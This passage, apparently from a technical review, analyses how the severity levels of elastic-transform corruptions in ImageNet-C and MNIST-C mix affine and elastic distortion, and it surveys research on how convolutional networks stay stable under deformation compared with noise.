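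Level 1 has no elastic distortion. It typically rotates the image by about 4 degrees, stretches or squeezes it by about 10 per cent along each axis and shifts its centre by one pixel. Level 2 adds an elastic displacement of about a twentieth of a pixel, which is too small to notice. This displacement is also hardly elastic, because σ is a fifth of the image's width. A comment in similar code, from the repository *foreground-prototypes-based-few-shot-learning*, calls the effect of that σ "more like affine".

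From level 3 upwards, the elastic part grows while the affine part shrinks. At level 5 they are about the same size, and together they move the content only half as far as at level 1. But the movement is much rougher with σ just under one pixel. Pixels four apart move almost independently, and 1 to 2 per cent of the image folds.

If a classifier does worse at level 5 than at level 1, the cause is probably the rougher distortion, since the content moves no further at level 5. Blur may also contribute, because level 1 interpolates the image once and the higher levels interpolate it twice.

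None of the five levels resembles the distortions that Simard and colleagues used for handwriting. Level 4 has nearly the same slope, but its displacement is less than a third of theirs and its σ is 1.3 pixels instead of 4. It slightly distorts edges and textures, whereas their settings bend whole strokes.

YAMLE applies the same fractions to images 64 pixels wide, the size used in Tiny ImageNet. The affine movement doubles in pixels, so it stays in proportion to the image. The elastic displacement doesn't grow, because it depends only on the ratio of α to σ. At level 5 it remains 0.54 pixels, which is half as large relative to the image, and the slope falls from 0.40 to 0.20. At the same severity level, the distortion is therefore more affine and less elastic on the larger images.

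### ImageNet-C: a jump between levels 2 and 3

The same calculation for an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide gives a different pattern.

| Severity level | Largest corner movement | Typical affine displacement | Typical elastic displacement | Slope of the elastic field | Expected folded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 14.5 | 1.2 | 0.001 | none |
| 2 | 44.8 | 29.1 | 4.1 | 0.16 | almost none |
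| 3 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.36 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.62 | 13% |

At level 1, σ is 157 pixels, so the smoothing comes close to averaging all 50,176 random numbers in the grid, and the usual displacement formula fails. An average of that many numbers has a standard deviation of 0.58/224, or 0.0026, and multiplying by α = 448 gives 1.2 pixels. Every pixel gets almost the same displacement, with a variation of about 0.15 pixels across the image. The "elastic" part of level 1 is thus a small uniform shift on top of a much larger affine distortion.

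Level 2 moves images far more than any other level in the benchmark. A typical image turns by about 10 degrees, stretches or shrinks by a quarter along each axis and shifts by 18 pixels at its centre. The corners of the square lie 74 pixels from the centre along each axis and can each move by up to 45, so an extremely unlikely draw could squash the image flat.

At level 3, the affine movement drops to a tenth of its previous size and stays there. Only α changes from level 3 to level 5, so these levels form a scale of increasing elastic distortion. At level 5, about 13 per cent of the image folds. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* notes in its table that higher severity means stronger warping, which is true of levels 3 to 5 but not of the whole scale.

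The corruption error adds up a model's errors at all five levels, so it can hide this break. Suppose one classifier misclassifies 60 per cent of the images at levels 1 and 2 and 40 per cent at levels 3 to 5, while another misclassifies 30 per cent at levels 1 and 2 and 60 per cent at levels 3 to 5. Each classifier's error rates sum to 240, so both have the same corruption error. But the first has trouble with tilted and stretched images and the second with local roughness, and they would probably need different remedies. Reporting levels 1 and 2 separately from levels 3 to 5 would show the difference.

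Studies that use only some of the levels have the same problem. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* uses levels 1, 3 and 5 as mild, moderate and severe corruption. With ImageNet-C's elastic settings, a "mild" image would move about five times as far as a "moderate" one.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, a benchmark in which affine distortions appear on their own. It consists of short sequences of images in which each frame differs slightly from the last. In a translation sequence, the picture slides from right to left one pixel at a time. Others rotate it, scale it or tilt it slightly in three dimensions. The score is the probability that the classifier's answer changes between adjacent frames, divided by the same probability for AlexNet. This measures stability rather than accuracy, so a classifier that gives every image the same label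 would get a perfect score.

### What image-quality measures make of the levels

The figures so far come from the settings in the code. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) instead measured the difference between each distorted image and its original in three ways. They applied 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, at all five severity levels, to photographs from COCO, an object detection dataset.

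PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the mean squared difference between corresponding pixel values, or MSE:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\ \text{decibels}.$$

A higher value means a smaller difference. At 20 decibels (dB), the root-mean-square pixel difference is 25.5 grey levels, a tenth of the full range. Each drop of 6 dB doubles the difference.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows at the same place in both images. If the windows have mean values *m*₁ and *m*₂, variances *v*₁ and *v*₂ and covariance *k*, then

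$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2m_1m_2+C_1)(2k+C_2)}{(m_1^2+m_2^2+C_1)(v_1+v_2+C_2)},$$

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1. Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, so that larger numbers mean more distortion.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the activations in several layers. Its developers fitted the weights of this comparison to people's judgements of which images look alike. Larger numbers again mean more distortion.

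| Severity level of elastic_transform | PSNR, dB | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 0.099 | 0.424 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 0.137 | 0.511 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 0.036 | 0.207 |
| 4 | 18.6 | 0.038 | 0.332 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 0.042 | 0.404 |

By all three measures, level 2 is the strongest distortion and level 3 the weakest, and level 5 is weaker than level 1. Several other corruptions, such as saturation and frost, have irregular steps, but elastic_transform is the only one of the 19 with its lowest PSNR at level 2. Becker and colleagues warn that some lower levels of elastic_transform can cause larger global displacements than higher ones. COCO photographs vary in size, so the displacements in pixels may differ from those calculated for ImageNet, but the break still falls between levels 2 and 3.

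It is safer to compare SSIM values only within a set of corruptions, because this set and another that Becker and colleagues tested do not seem to be on the same SSIM scale. Gaussian blur at level 5 has a 1 − SSIM of 0.032 in this set and 0.393 in the other, although its PSNR and LPIPS values are close in the two sets.

### Why pixel measures can misjudge a displacement

All three measures compare the two images place by place, which suits noise better than movement. For a pure shift by a distance *d*, and ignoring the borders, the mean squared difference is

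$$\mathrm{MSE}(d)=2V\,\big(1-\rho(d)\big),$$

where *V* is the variance of the pixel values and ρ(*d*) is the correlation between values that lie *d* apart in the original. The result depends on the texture of the picture as much as on the distance. In a clear sky, ρ stays near 1 and even a large shift costs almost nothing. In grass or fur, it falls within a few pixels. Once it has reached zero, moving the image further makes no difference to the PSNR.

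An extreme case is a pattern of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide. Shifting it by one pixel changes every value by 255 and gives a PSNR of 0 dB, the worst possible. Shifting it by two pixels restores the pattern, so the PSNR is infinite if the borders are ignored.

Photographs are a less extreme case, but the problem remains. Becker and colleagues report a PSNR of 13.1 dB for Gaussian noise at level 4, and the PSNR of elastic_transform at level 2 is slightly lower. Yet the noise damages every part of the picture, while most of the elastic_transform image is intact but displaced. A person would probably find the object more easily in the elastic_transform image.

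PSNR also changes little with the roughness at the upper end of the scale, falling by only half a decibel from level 3 to level 5 while LPIPS nearly doubles. This fits the calculation from the code, in which the affine movement stays the same and only the elastic part grows. The network behind LPIPS presumably responds to the broken edges and textures. Becker and colleagues treat all three measures as descriptions of distortion strength, not as predictions of how hard a picture is to recognise, which is an important distinction for elastic_transform.

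A measure can also allow for small movements. Raveendran, Singh and Kumar (2020), in *Complex Wavelet SSIM based Image Data Augmentation*, used CW-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works on complex wavelet coefficients. Each coefficient describes a small patch of the image by a strength and a phase, and the phase records where within the patch the pattern lies. A small shift changes the phases of neighbouring coefficients by about the same angle. Writing *c* and *c′* for the coefficients of the two images, the index is

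$$\text{CW-SSIM}=\frac{2\left|\sum_i c_i\,\overline{c'_i}\right|+K}{\sum_i|c_i|^2+\sum_i|c'_i|^2+K},$$

where *K* is a small constant and the bar denotes the complex conjugate. A common change of phase multiplies the whole sum in the numerator by a number of absolute value 1, so the index stays the same. If an elastic distortion moves neighbouring bits of the image in different directions, the phases no longer change together and the index falls. CW-SSIM therefore comes closer than PSNR to separating roughness from distance, though only as long as the movement is small compared with the wavelets.

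Some researchers now set severity levels by measurement. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adds six simulated sensor and transmission faults, such as dead pixels and missing scan lines, and adjusts their five levels using image-similarity metrics before testing any model. The paper cautions that the same level can differ in difficulty between types of corruption, so levels are comparable only within one type. For elastic_transform, levels are not comparable even within the type. Calibrating it by PSNR alone would be a poor solution, because a scale with even steps in decibels could still mix distance and roughness. Two separate scales, one for the affine movement and one for the slope of the elastic field, would be easier to interpret.

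### The single strength in MNIST-C

MNIST-C has only one strength per corruption, which avoids the problem of uneven levels. Mu and Gilmer began with 31 corruptions from earlier work on robustness and image processing. For each, they defined a range of strengths and chose one at which networks made more mistakes but the digits remained readable. They then trained and tested convolutional networks on combinations of the 31 and kept 15 that covered many kinds of failure with little overlap.

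MNIST-C tests shear, scale, rotation and translation separately. This is more informative than elastic_transform, which applies all four at once and gives a single score, because it can show that a network does badly on translated digits but well on rotated ones. Mu and Gilmer justify the four distortions as changes that a different camera position could cause.

Mu and Gilmer published the corruptions they left out of MNIST-C, including elastic_transform, in a separate file of "leftovers". Researchers can still test on them, but the results don't count towards a standard MNIST-C score. They give only general reasons for leaving out corruptions, mainly that a corruption looked like another or caused similar errors. An elastic_transform that is largely an affine distortion would overlap with shear, scale, rotate and translate, which may explain why they left it out.

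Mu and Gilmer tuned the strength of each MNIST-C corruption until it exposed weaknesses in convolutional networks. High error rates on the benchmark therefore show that such weaknesses exist, but not how often a real scanner or camera would trigger them. The four affine distortions are also difficult to compare. Translation causes by far the most errors in a plain network, but nobody has established that the chosen shift is as large, by any common measure, as the chosen rotation. Each corruption has only one strength, so a reader can't tell whether a network fails gradually or suddenly as the distortion grows.

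### Whether the label still fits

All these benchmarks keep the original labels, even where a distortion has made a digit unreadable or turned it into another one.

Mu and Gilmer checked the labels by "thorough visual inspection". They also looked at digits that a simple network had misclassified and found most of these easy for a person to read. This is a stricter test than looking at random digits, because ambiguous digits are more likely to be misclassified. Some of the remaining errors may still be due to ambiguous digits rather than to the network. Mu and Gilmer compare their networks with human-level performance but give no error rate for human readers.

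Raveendran and colleagues' elastic distortions made some digits unreadable, but they don't report how often this happened. The strength of the distortions is also uncertain because their tables list σ = 34 and α between 2 and 10, which suggests they may have swapped Simard's σ and α.

They suggest removing bad digits automatically with a program that compares each distorted digit with its original and keeps it only if the CW-SSIM exceeds a threshold. This should catch digits that have fallen apart. It is less reliable for digits that have changed class, because CW-SSIM measures similarity to the original rather than readability. For example, an open 4 becomes a 9 if its two upper tips move together, although nearly all the ink stays where it was. Conversely, a large shift lowers the similarity without making the digit harder to read.

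Whether rotation makes a digit's label wrong or ambiguous depends on the angle and the digit. The digits 6 and 9, which turn into each other when upside down, make up about a fifth of the MNIST test images. If a researcher turned every test digit upside down and kept the labels, a perfect reader would score only about 80 per cent, and at angles near 90 degrees even a perfect reader would often have to guess between 6 and 9. An average over all angles from 0 to 360 degrees therefore includes errors that a network could avoid only by learning to recognise the digit's original orientation from incidental features, such as the slant or thickness of the strokes. Small rotations do not make 6 and 9 look alike, but they can make other pairs harder to tell apart, which is why Cireşan and colleagues halved their range of angles for 1 and 7.

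This is less of a problem for photographs, since an upside-down truck is still a truck. But the object may leave the frame, or folding may destroy the details that distinguish it from a similar object. In ImageNet-C's elastic_transform, the risk of the object leaving the frame is greatest at level 2, and the risk of losing those details is greatest at level 5. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering how models represent images, excludes level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often obscures the object, and gives fog, frost and noise as examples. Excluding level 5 of elastic_transform would remove the images with the most folding but keep those with the largest displacements.

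Object detection has a stricter requirement because its labels include object positions. Becker and colleagues point out that elastic_transform moves the objects in COCO images but not their bounding boxes, so part of the measured performance loss comes from misplaced boxes.

Suppose an object fills a box 50 pixels wide, and the distortion moves it 15 pixels sideways while the labelled box stays in place. A perfect detector draws its box around the object's new position. The two boxes overlap by 35 pixels and together span 65, so their intersection over union, the usual measure of agreement, is 35/65, or 0.54. Becker and colleagues average their detection scores over agreement thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. If the thresholds rise in the usual steps of 0.05, the perfect detector passes only the lowest of the ten. Classification labels contain no positions, so classifiers don't have this problem,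 and detection results for elastic_transform are weak evidence about them.

The most direct way to check whether distorted images keep their labels would be to show the same images to people. Geirhos and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2017, comparing people and neural networks on noisy and elastically deformed images. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, people and networks made different patterns of errors, and training a network further on particular corruptions did not help it with others. The difference in error patterns is a reason not to use a network's accuracy to judge whether a distorted image is still recognisable.

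That experiment does not provide a human error rate for each level of elastic_transform. Hendrycks and Dietterich also report their scores without a human baseline, relying on the general observation that people cope well with unfamiliar corruptions. This is plausible for a photograph tilted by 10 degrees, but less certain for one in which an eighth of the area has folded, especially if people must distinguish two similar breeds of dog. If people misidentified 5 per cent of the images at some level, a network with a 10 per cent error rate there would be much closer to the best achievable result than its score suggests.

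## How networks respond to displacement and to noise

Accuracy on distorted images measures only how often a classifier is right. Researchers can also measure how much the network's output, or the activity in one of its layers, changes when the image content moves. These measurements help explain why some networks tolerate distortion, and why tolerating noise is different from tolerating distortion.

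### Limits on pixel change do not cover movement

A small shift can change an image's pixel values more than erasing its content would. For example, a vertical pen stroke might be one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, with the value 1 on a background of 0. Shifting it one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels by 1 each, which gives a Euclidean distance of √40, or about 6.3. Erasing it changes 20 pixels by 1 each, which gives a distance of √20, or about 4.5.

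Many robustness guarantees cover every altered image within a certain pixel distance of the original. A guarantee up to a distance of 2 does not cover the shifted stroke. Raising the limit to 6.3 would cover it, but would also cover the blank image, which no classifier should have to give the same label. Limiting the change in each pixel doesn't help either, because the shift turns some white pixels black and some black pixels white. A guarantee for small movements therefore has to limit the movement itself.

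### The theory of deformation stability

Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, and Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, start from the observation that small smooth deformations rarely change what an image shows. A good representation Φ, meaning a list of numbers computed from the image, should therefore change little under them. If τ is the displacement field and *L*τ*x* the deformed version of image *x*, they require

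$$\|\Phi(L_\tau x)-\Phi(x)\|\;\le\; C\,\|x\|\,\sup_u|\nabla\tau(u)| .$$

The left side is the distance the representation moves. On the right, ‖*x*‖ is the length of the image as a vector of pixel values, the last factor is the steepest slope of the displacement field, and *C* is the same constant for all images and deformations. A uniform shift has no slope, so it must leave the representation unchanged. An enlargement by 1 per cent has a slope of 0.01 everywhere, so it can change the representation only slightly, even though it moves the edge of a 224-pixel photograph by more than a pixel.

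The condition does not require ignoring all deformations because, as Bruna and Mallat point out, a large enough deformation turns a 1 into a 7.

It is easy to build a representation that stays the same when an image shifts, but hard to satisfy the whole condition. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, an amplitude and a phase, which records the wave's position. Shifting the image changes only the phases, so a list of the amplitudes stays the same. Enlarging the image can change that list considerably. If a photograph contains a fine pattern with 56 cycles across its width, enlarging it by 2 per cent leaves about 55 cycles in the frame, which moves the pattern's amplitude to a different place in the list. A broad pattern with two cycles drops to 1.96 and hardly changes. Mallat proves that this change grows with frequency, so no single *C* works for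 every image.

Scattering networks avoid this by using wavelets, which are waves only a few cycles long. Over so short a distance, a slight stretch barely puts the pattern out of step with the wavelet. The network measures the strength of each wavelet's response and averages it over a window 2^*J* pixels wide. To recover detail that the averaging loses, a further layer applies wavelets to the strengths before averaging them. For a network with up to *m* layers, the result is

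$$\|S_J(L_\tau x)-S_J x\|\;\le\; C\,m\,\|x\|\left(2^{-J}\|\tau\|_\infty+\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty\right),$$

where ‖τ‖∞ is the largest displacement and ‖∇τ‖∞ the steepest slope. The first term compares the displacement with the averaging window. For the typical displacement and slope of Simard's digits (1.4 pixels and 0.24), a window of 8 pixels gives 0.18 for the first term and 0.24 for the second. A window of 32 pixels cuts the first term to 0.04 but leaves the second as it was. Averaging over a larger area thus protects against movement but not against bending, and it discards information about where things are.

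The inequality omits a term for the curvature of the displacement field, and this term is negligible only if the field is smooth. For Gaussian-smoothed random fields, the typical curvature is about 1.2/σ times the typical slope. This ratio is 0.3 at σ = 4 but exceeds 1 when σ is just under one pixel. The proof also requires slopes below 1, which rules out folding. The theorem therefore does not cover the roughest benchmark levels.

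Later theorems extend the theory to other transforms and kinds of image. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Based on the Special Affine Fourier Transform*, Ramakrishnan and Varrier (2026) list deformation bounds for images without high frequencies and for "cartoon functions", which have smooth regions separated by sharp edges, and prove similar results for their own transform. They also cite work by Nicola and colleagues in which stability can fail when the deformation is less regular.

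These theorems concern filters that the designer chooses in advance, whereas ordinary networks learn theirs. For learned networks, it is difficult even to bound how much the output can change per unit of pixel change, and *Generalized moduli of continuity under irregular or random deformations via multiscale analysis* (2021) describes a thorough analysis of this as an open problem in general. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether trained networks are stable under deformation.

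### Stability without pooling

Ruderman and colleagues measured stability layer by layer, using smooth displacement fields interpolated from control points. For a layer with activations *r*(*x*), they calculated

$$\frac{d_{\cos}\big(r(x),\,r(\tau(x))\big)}{\text{median}\;d_{\cos}\big(r(x),\,r(y)\big)},$$

where *d*cos is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, and *x* and *y* are different images. A score of 0 means that the deformation left the direction of the activations unchanged. A score of 1 means that it changed them as much as swapping the image for an unrelated one typically would. They averaged the scores over 128 images and repeated each experiment with five random starts.

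Many convolutional networks have pooling layers, which are a common explanation of why these networks tolerate small movements. A pooling layer replaces each 2 by 2 block of activations with its maximum or average, so a feature can move within the block with little effect. Ruderman and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 by comparing max-pooling and average-pooling with three alternatives. One kept the top-left value of each block, and the other two used learned filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image, in this case in steps of two pixels. On ImageNet they compared max-pooling with one of the learned versions.

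Before training, the networks with pooling were more stable to deformation than those without it. Training made the networks with pooling considerably more sensitive and the networks without it more stable, and both ended up with nearly the same pattern of sensitivity across their layers. Pooling was therefore neither necessary, since networks without it learned the same stability, nor sufficient, since it initially made networks more stable than the task required.

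Much of the learned stability came from smooth filters. If neighbouring weights in a filter are similar, the filter averages over neighbouring positions, much as pooling does. Ruderman and colleagues measured smoothness by adding up the differences between adjacent weights and dividing by the total size of the weights. A constant filter scores 0, and their random starting filters scored about 1.87. When they blurred the random filters of an untrained network, the network became more stable. They also built artificial tasks in which each class consisted of deformed copies of a single MNIST digit. Stronger deformations led to smoother learned filters. Training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also smoothed the filters.

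When the researchers gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, networks with different downsampling layers no longer converged to the same pattern of stability. Apparently a network learns this degree of stability because it helps to sort real images into real classes, and without such a task the architecture largely determines how stable the network is.

Ruderman and colleagues measured only average sensitivity to one family of deformations, and only at the beginning and end of training. They didn't examine whether more stable networks make fewer errors.

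### Relative stability

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, took up the question of errors. They built displacement fields from sine waves. With *u* and *v* running from 0 to 1 across the image, the horizontal displacement is

$$\tau_u=\sum_{i^2+j^2\le c^2}C_{ij}\,\sin(i\pi u)\,\sin(j\pi v),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(C_{ij})=\frac{T}{i^2+j^2},$$

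where *i* and *j* are positive whole numbers and the coefficients *C*ᵢⱼ are random draws from normal distributions with mean zero. The vertical displacement has the same form with separate draws. All the sines are zero at the border, so the frame stays in place. Among all distributions with the same average squared slope, this one has the greatest entropy, which means that it builds in no further preference for any kind of deformation.

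The parameter *T*, called a temperature in the paper by analogy with physics, controls the strength of the distortion. The cut-off *c* removes the finer waves. At *c* = 3, the displacement in each direction combines only four waves, and the finest completes one cycle across the image.

Petrini and colleagues chose *T* so that the typical displacement, δ, was one pixel. At much smaller displacements, the result depended on the interpolation method rather than on the movement. If *T* is too large, the image folds and the deformation is no longer a diffeomorphism. The series above gives the slopes for a CIFAR-10 image if δ is the root-mean-square length of the displacement over the whole image.

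| Cut-off *c* | Waves per direction | Typical displacement per axis, pixels | Typical slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 15 | 162 | 0.7 | 0.34 |

At *c* = 15, slopes this steep would fold just under 1 per cent of the image. The main comparison of architectures used *c* = 3, where almost no folding occurs.

For each network, the researchers then compared the effect of the deformation with that of pixel noise of equal size. If *f* is the network's output and η is random noise, the relative stability is

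$$R=\frac{D}{G}=\frac{\big\langle\|f(\tau x)-f(x)\|^2\big\rangle}{\big\langle\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2\big\rangle}.$$

The brackets denote the median over test images and random draws, and the length of η equals the average pixel distance between an image and its deformed copy. For the shifted stroke above, the matching noise would change each of the 784 pixels by about 0.23. *D* and *G* are the numerator and denominator of *R*, each divided by the typical squared difference between the outputs for two unrelated images. This divisor cancels in *R*.

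Despite its name, *R* is low when a network is stable. An *R* of 1 means that deformation and noise move the output equally far. Because the formula squares the distances, an *R* of 0.01 means that deformation moves the output a tenth as far as noise does.

### What relative stability has to do with error

Before training, *R* was close to 1 in modern convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1. The networks therefore became relatively stable through training, not through their architecture alone. They also needed enough data. On CIFAR-10, *R* began to fall only at about 1,000 training images and kept falling as the training set grew.

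Simpler networks did not improve in the same way. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, *R* started near 1 and rose during training. For LeNet, an early convolutional network, *R* reached about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 but stayed above 1 on the other datasets. Petrini (2023) adds in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* that fully connected networks can learn to ignore irrelevant straight-line directions in the space of images but may handle smooth deformations poorly. When the architecture suits the task so badly, a method that learns no features may do better.

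Petrini and colleagues then trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, from fully connected networks to EfficientNets, and compared *R* with the error on ordinary test images. The correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.97, and the points lay close to the curve

$$\text{error}\approx 0.2\sqrt{R}.$$

This gives an error of about 6 per cent at *R* = 0.1 and 2 per cent at *R* = 0.01. Half the error corresponds to a quarter of the *R* value. Neither depth nor skip connections (shortcuts that carry activations past some layers) tracked the error nearly as well as *R* did.

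The correlation was weaker on most other datasets.

| Dataset | Error and *D* (deformation) | Error and *G* (noise) | Error and *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk to 32 pixels | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

On SVHN, sensitivity to deformation alone tracked the error better than *R* did. On Tiny ImageNet, the simplest networks failed to train, and their absence from the comparison may have lowered the correlation by narrowing the range of errors. The figure of 0.97 and the factor of 0.2 are therefore best read as results for CIFAR-10 only.

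### Why better networks react more to noise

The negative values in the middle column are surprising because they mean that networks with lower errors were more sensitive to noise. For every dataset and architecture tested, *G* rose as the training set grew, but *D* had no consistent trend. A low *R* can therefore come from greater sensitivity to noise, without any gain in tolerance of deformation. For example, if *D* stays at 0.01 while *G* rises from 0.02 to 0.5, *R* falls from 0.5 to 0.02, although deformed images move the output as far as before.

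Petrini and colleagues suggest that a good classifier's output has to change steeply near the boundary between two classes. More training images reveal more of the boundary, and the output becomes steeper in more places. Noise points in random directions, so some of it moves the image in directions where the output changes steeply, while a smooth deformation mostly moves the image in directions that don't affect its class.

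They illustrate this with a model in which only one coordinate determines the label. Two training points on opposite sides of a class boundary may lie far apart because their irrelevant coordinates differ. If a network ignores those coordinates, the points are close together in the one that remains, so the network needs a steep slope to separate them, and that slope applies all along the boundary. A network that uses the irrelevant coordinates can fit both points with a gentle slope and learns less about where the boundary runs.

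*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) explains why noise builds up from layer to layer while the effect of a small displacement fades. Averaging neighbouring activations reduces the effect of the displacement, and it would normally cancel noise too, since positive and negative values offset each other. But convolutional networks commonly set negative activations to zero between layers. After this step, noise that had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has a mean of 0.4, which averaging cannot remove.

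They confirmed this in simple networks trained on images with two bright pixels, where the label depended on whether the pixels were closer together than a fixed distance. The filters became almost constant, so the convolutional layers turned into averaging layers. This agrees with the smoother filters Ruderman and colleagues had found.

In networks trained on real images, averaging over positions explains only part of the stability. Tomasini and colleagues randomly rewired the connections between the channels of successive layers (a channel is the output of one filter) but kept the filters. *R* still fell from layer to layer, but by less. The networks must therefore also combine filters that respond to rotated, stretched or sheared versions of the same feature. The link between error and *R* also held when the researchers added some noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, so it isn't simply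 a result of training on clean images.

### Correlation and cause

A correlation across architectures cannot show that low *R* causes low error, because a ResNet differs from a fully connected network in many ways besides its stability. Low error could also cause low *R*. An accurate network gives an image and its slightly deformed copy similar outputs because both belong to the same class, so accuracy alone tends to keep the numerator of *R* small.

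Both could also have a common cause. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) use artificial data with a layered structure to explain the correlation. Each class generates a few large features, and each of these generates smaller ones, as a dog has a head and the head has eyes. Every feature has several interchangeable versions, called synonyms. Empty space around the features lets them move slightly without changing the class.

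A network trained on these data learned to ignore differences between synonyms and small movements at about the same training set size, and its error dropped at that point. Stability under movement accompanied low error because both appeared when the network learned the layered structure. Making such a network ignore movement alone would presumably not teach it which features are synonyms.

In the model, the number of training examples a convolutional network needs to learn to tolerate movement grows as *k*², where *k* is the number of positions each feature can occupy. Three positions instead of one therefore require about nine times as many examples.

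To establish a cause, researchers would have to change only a network's stability and see whether its error also changes. Petrini and colleagues trained some networks on smoothly deformed images, which lowered *R* as expected. They used this experiment to check whether *R* merely reflected the choice of training images, and found that it did not. They did not use it to test whether the error fell along with *R*.

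### Where noise, blur and warps put their energy

Corruptions also differ in the frequencies they affect. Low frequencies carry an image's broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry its edges and fine texture. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, subtracted each CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted version and calculated the frequencies in the difference. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. Many blurs mainly affect the high ones, and fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low ones.

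The energy of a distortion depends on the image and on the size of the movement. Shifting a wave with a period of *p* pixels by *d* pixels changes it by 2|sin(π*d*/*p*)| times its amplitude. In photographs, a wave's amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, and therefore roughly proportional to its period.

| Period of the wave, pixels | Change after a one-pixel shift, relative to the wave's amplitude | The same multiplied by the period |
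|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.20 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.0 |

A small shift changes high-frequency waves most in proportion to their amplitude, but photographs contain less of them. These effects nearly cancel, so a one-pixel shift changes low and high frequencies by similar amounts, almost as white noise does. Larger shifts put more of their energy into low frequencies, because no wave can change by more than twice its amplitude and low-frequency waves are the strongest. An elastic distortion acts roughly like a separate shift in each small neighbourhood, so the same estimate applies if the displacement field is smooth. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) repeats the measurement of Yin and colleagues for elastic distortion, fog and Gaussian blur, on a logarithmic scale that also shows the faint high-frequency part of fog.

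Distortions with similar spectra can affect a network differently. A shift changes an image along the edges of objects, whereas noise changes it anywhere. Yin and colleagues found that training a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog lowered its accuracy on foggy images from 96 to 91 per cent at the lowest severity level and from 74 to 46 per cent at the highest.

The frequency of a distortion predicts some trade-offs in robustness. Yin and colleagues added single waves of a fixed size to test images and measured the error at each frequency. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise or adversarial examples made networks much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy from 86 to 55 per cent under the strongest contrast change.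 *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises the trade-off: networks biased towards low frequencies are more robust to high-frequency noise, and vice versa. A small warp affects both low and high frequencies, so this trade-off does not clearly predict how networks respond to elastic distortion.

Researchers still use these methods. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) maps errors by frequency on CIFAR-10 to evaluate a new training method, and leaves the same analysis on larger images to future work. *FSANet* (2026), a study of image segmentation, finds that the loss of high frequencies from blur carries over into the network's features, while the first part of the network removes most of the high-frequency energy that noise adds.

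The frequency labels can be confusing because papers apply them differently. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) calls Gaussian blur a low-frequency corruption, presumably because the low frequencies remain in the picture. Yin and colleagues put many blurs at the high-frequency end because those are the frequencies that change.

### Vision transformers and rougher distortions

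The 15 architectures behind the 0.97 correlation do not include a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets all the patches exchange information. Recent work on related questions does not repeat the comparison with noise. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The researchers transformed an image, extracted the features, reversed the transformation on the features and used them to label each part of the image. The overlap between predicted and true regions scored 0.762 without a transformation and 0.760 when the image was shifted with wrap-around at the border. It dropped to 0.476 for upside-down images and 0.456 for a quarter turn. The scores are weak evidence of how the network handles small elastic distortions, because these are large rigid movements and the test measures whether the features move along with the image.

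*Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) is closer to the earlier work because it uses smooth deformations to compare trained models. It selects a small set of deformations using one group of models and finds that the resulting contrast in sensitivity also appears in other models and images. This contrast is meant to distinguish models by what they are sensitive to and does not measure which model makes fewer errors.

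More basically, measurements of output change don't account for the gap between the correct class's score and its nearest rival's. If those scores are 5.0 and 4.8, a distortion that moves each by 0.2 in the wrong direction changes the network's answer. If they are 9 and 1, even a movement ten times as large would not. Two networks with the same *R* can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy. *R* is also a typical value over random deformations, so a network with a low *R* may still fail on a deformation chosen to cause an error.

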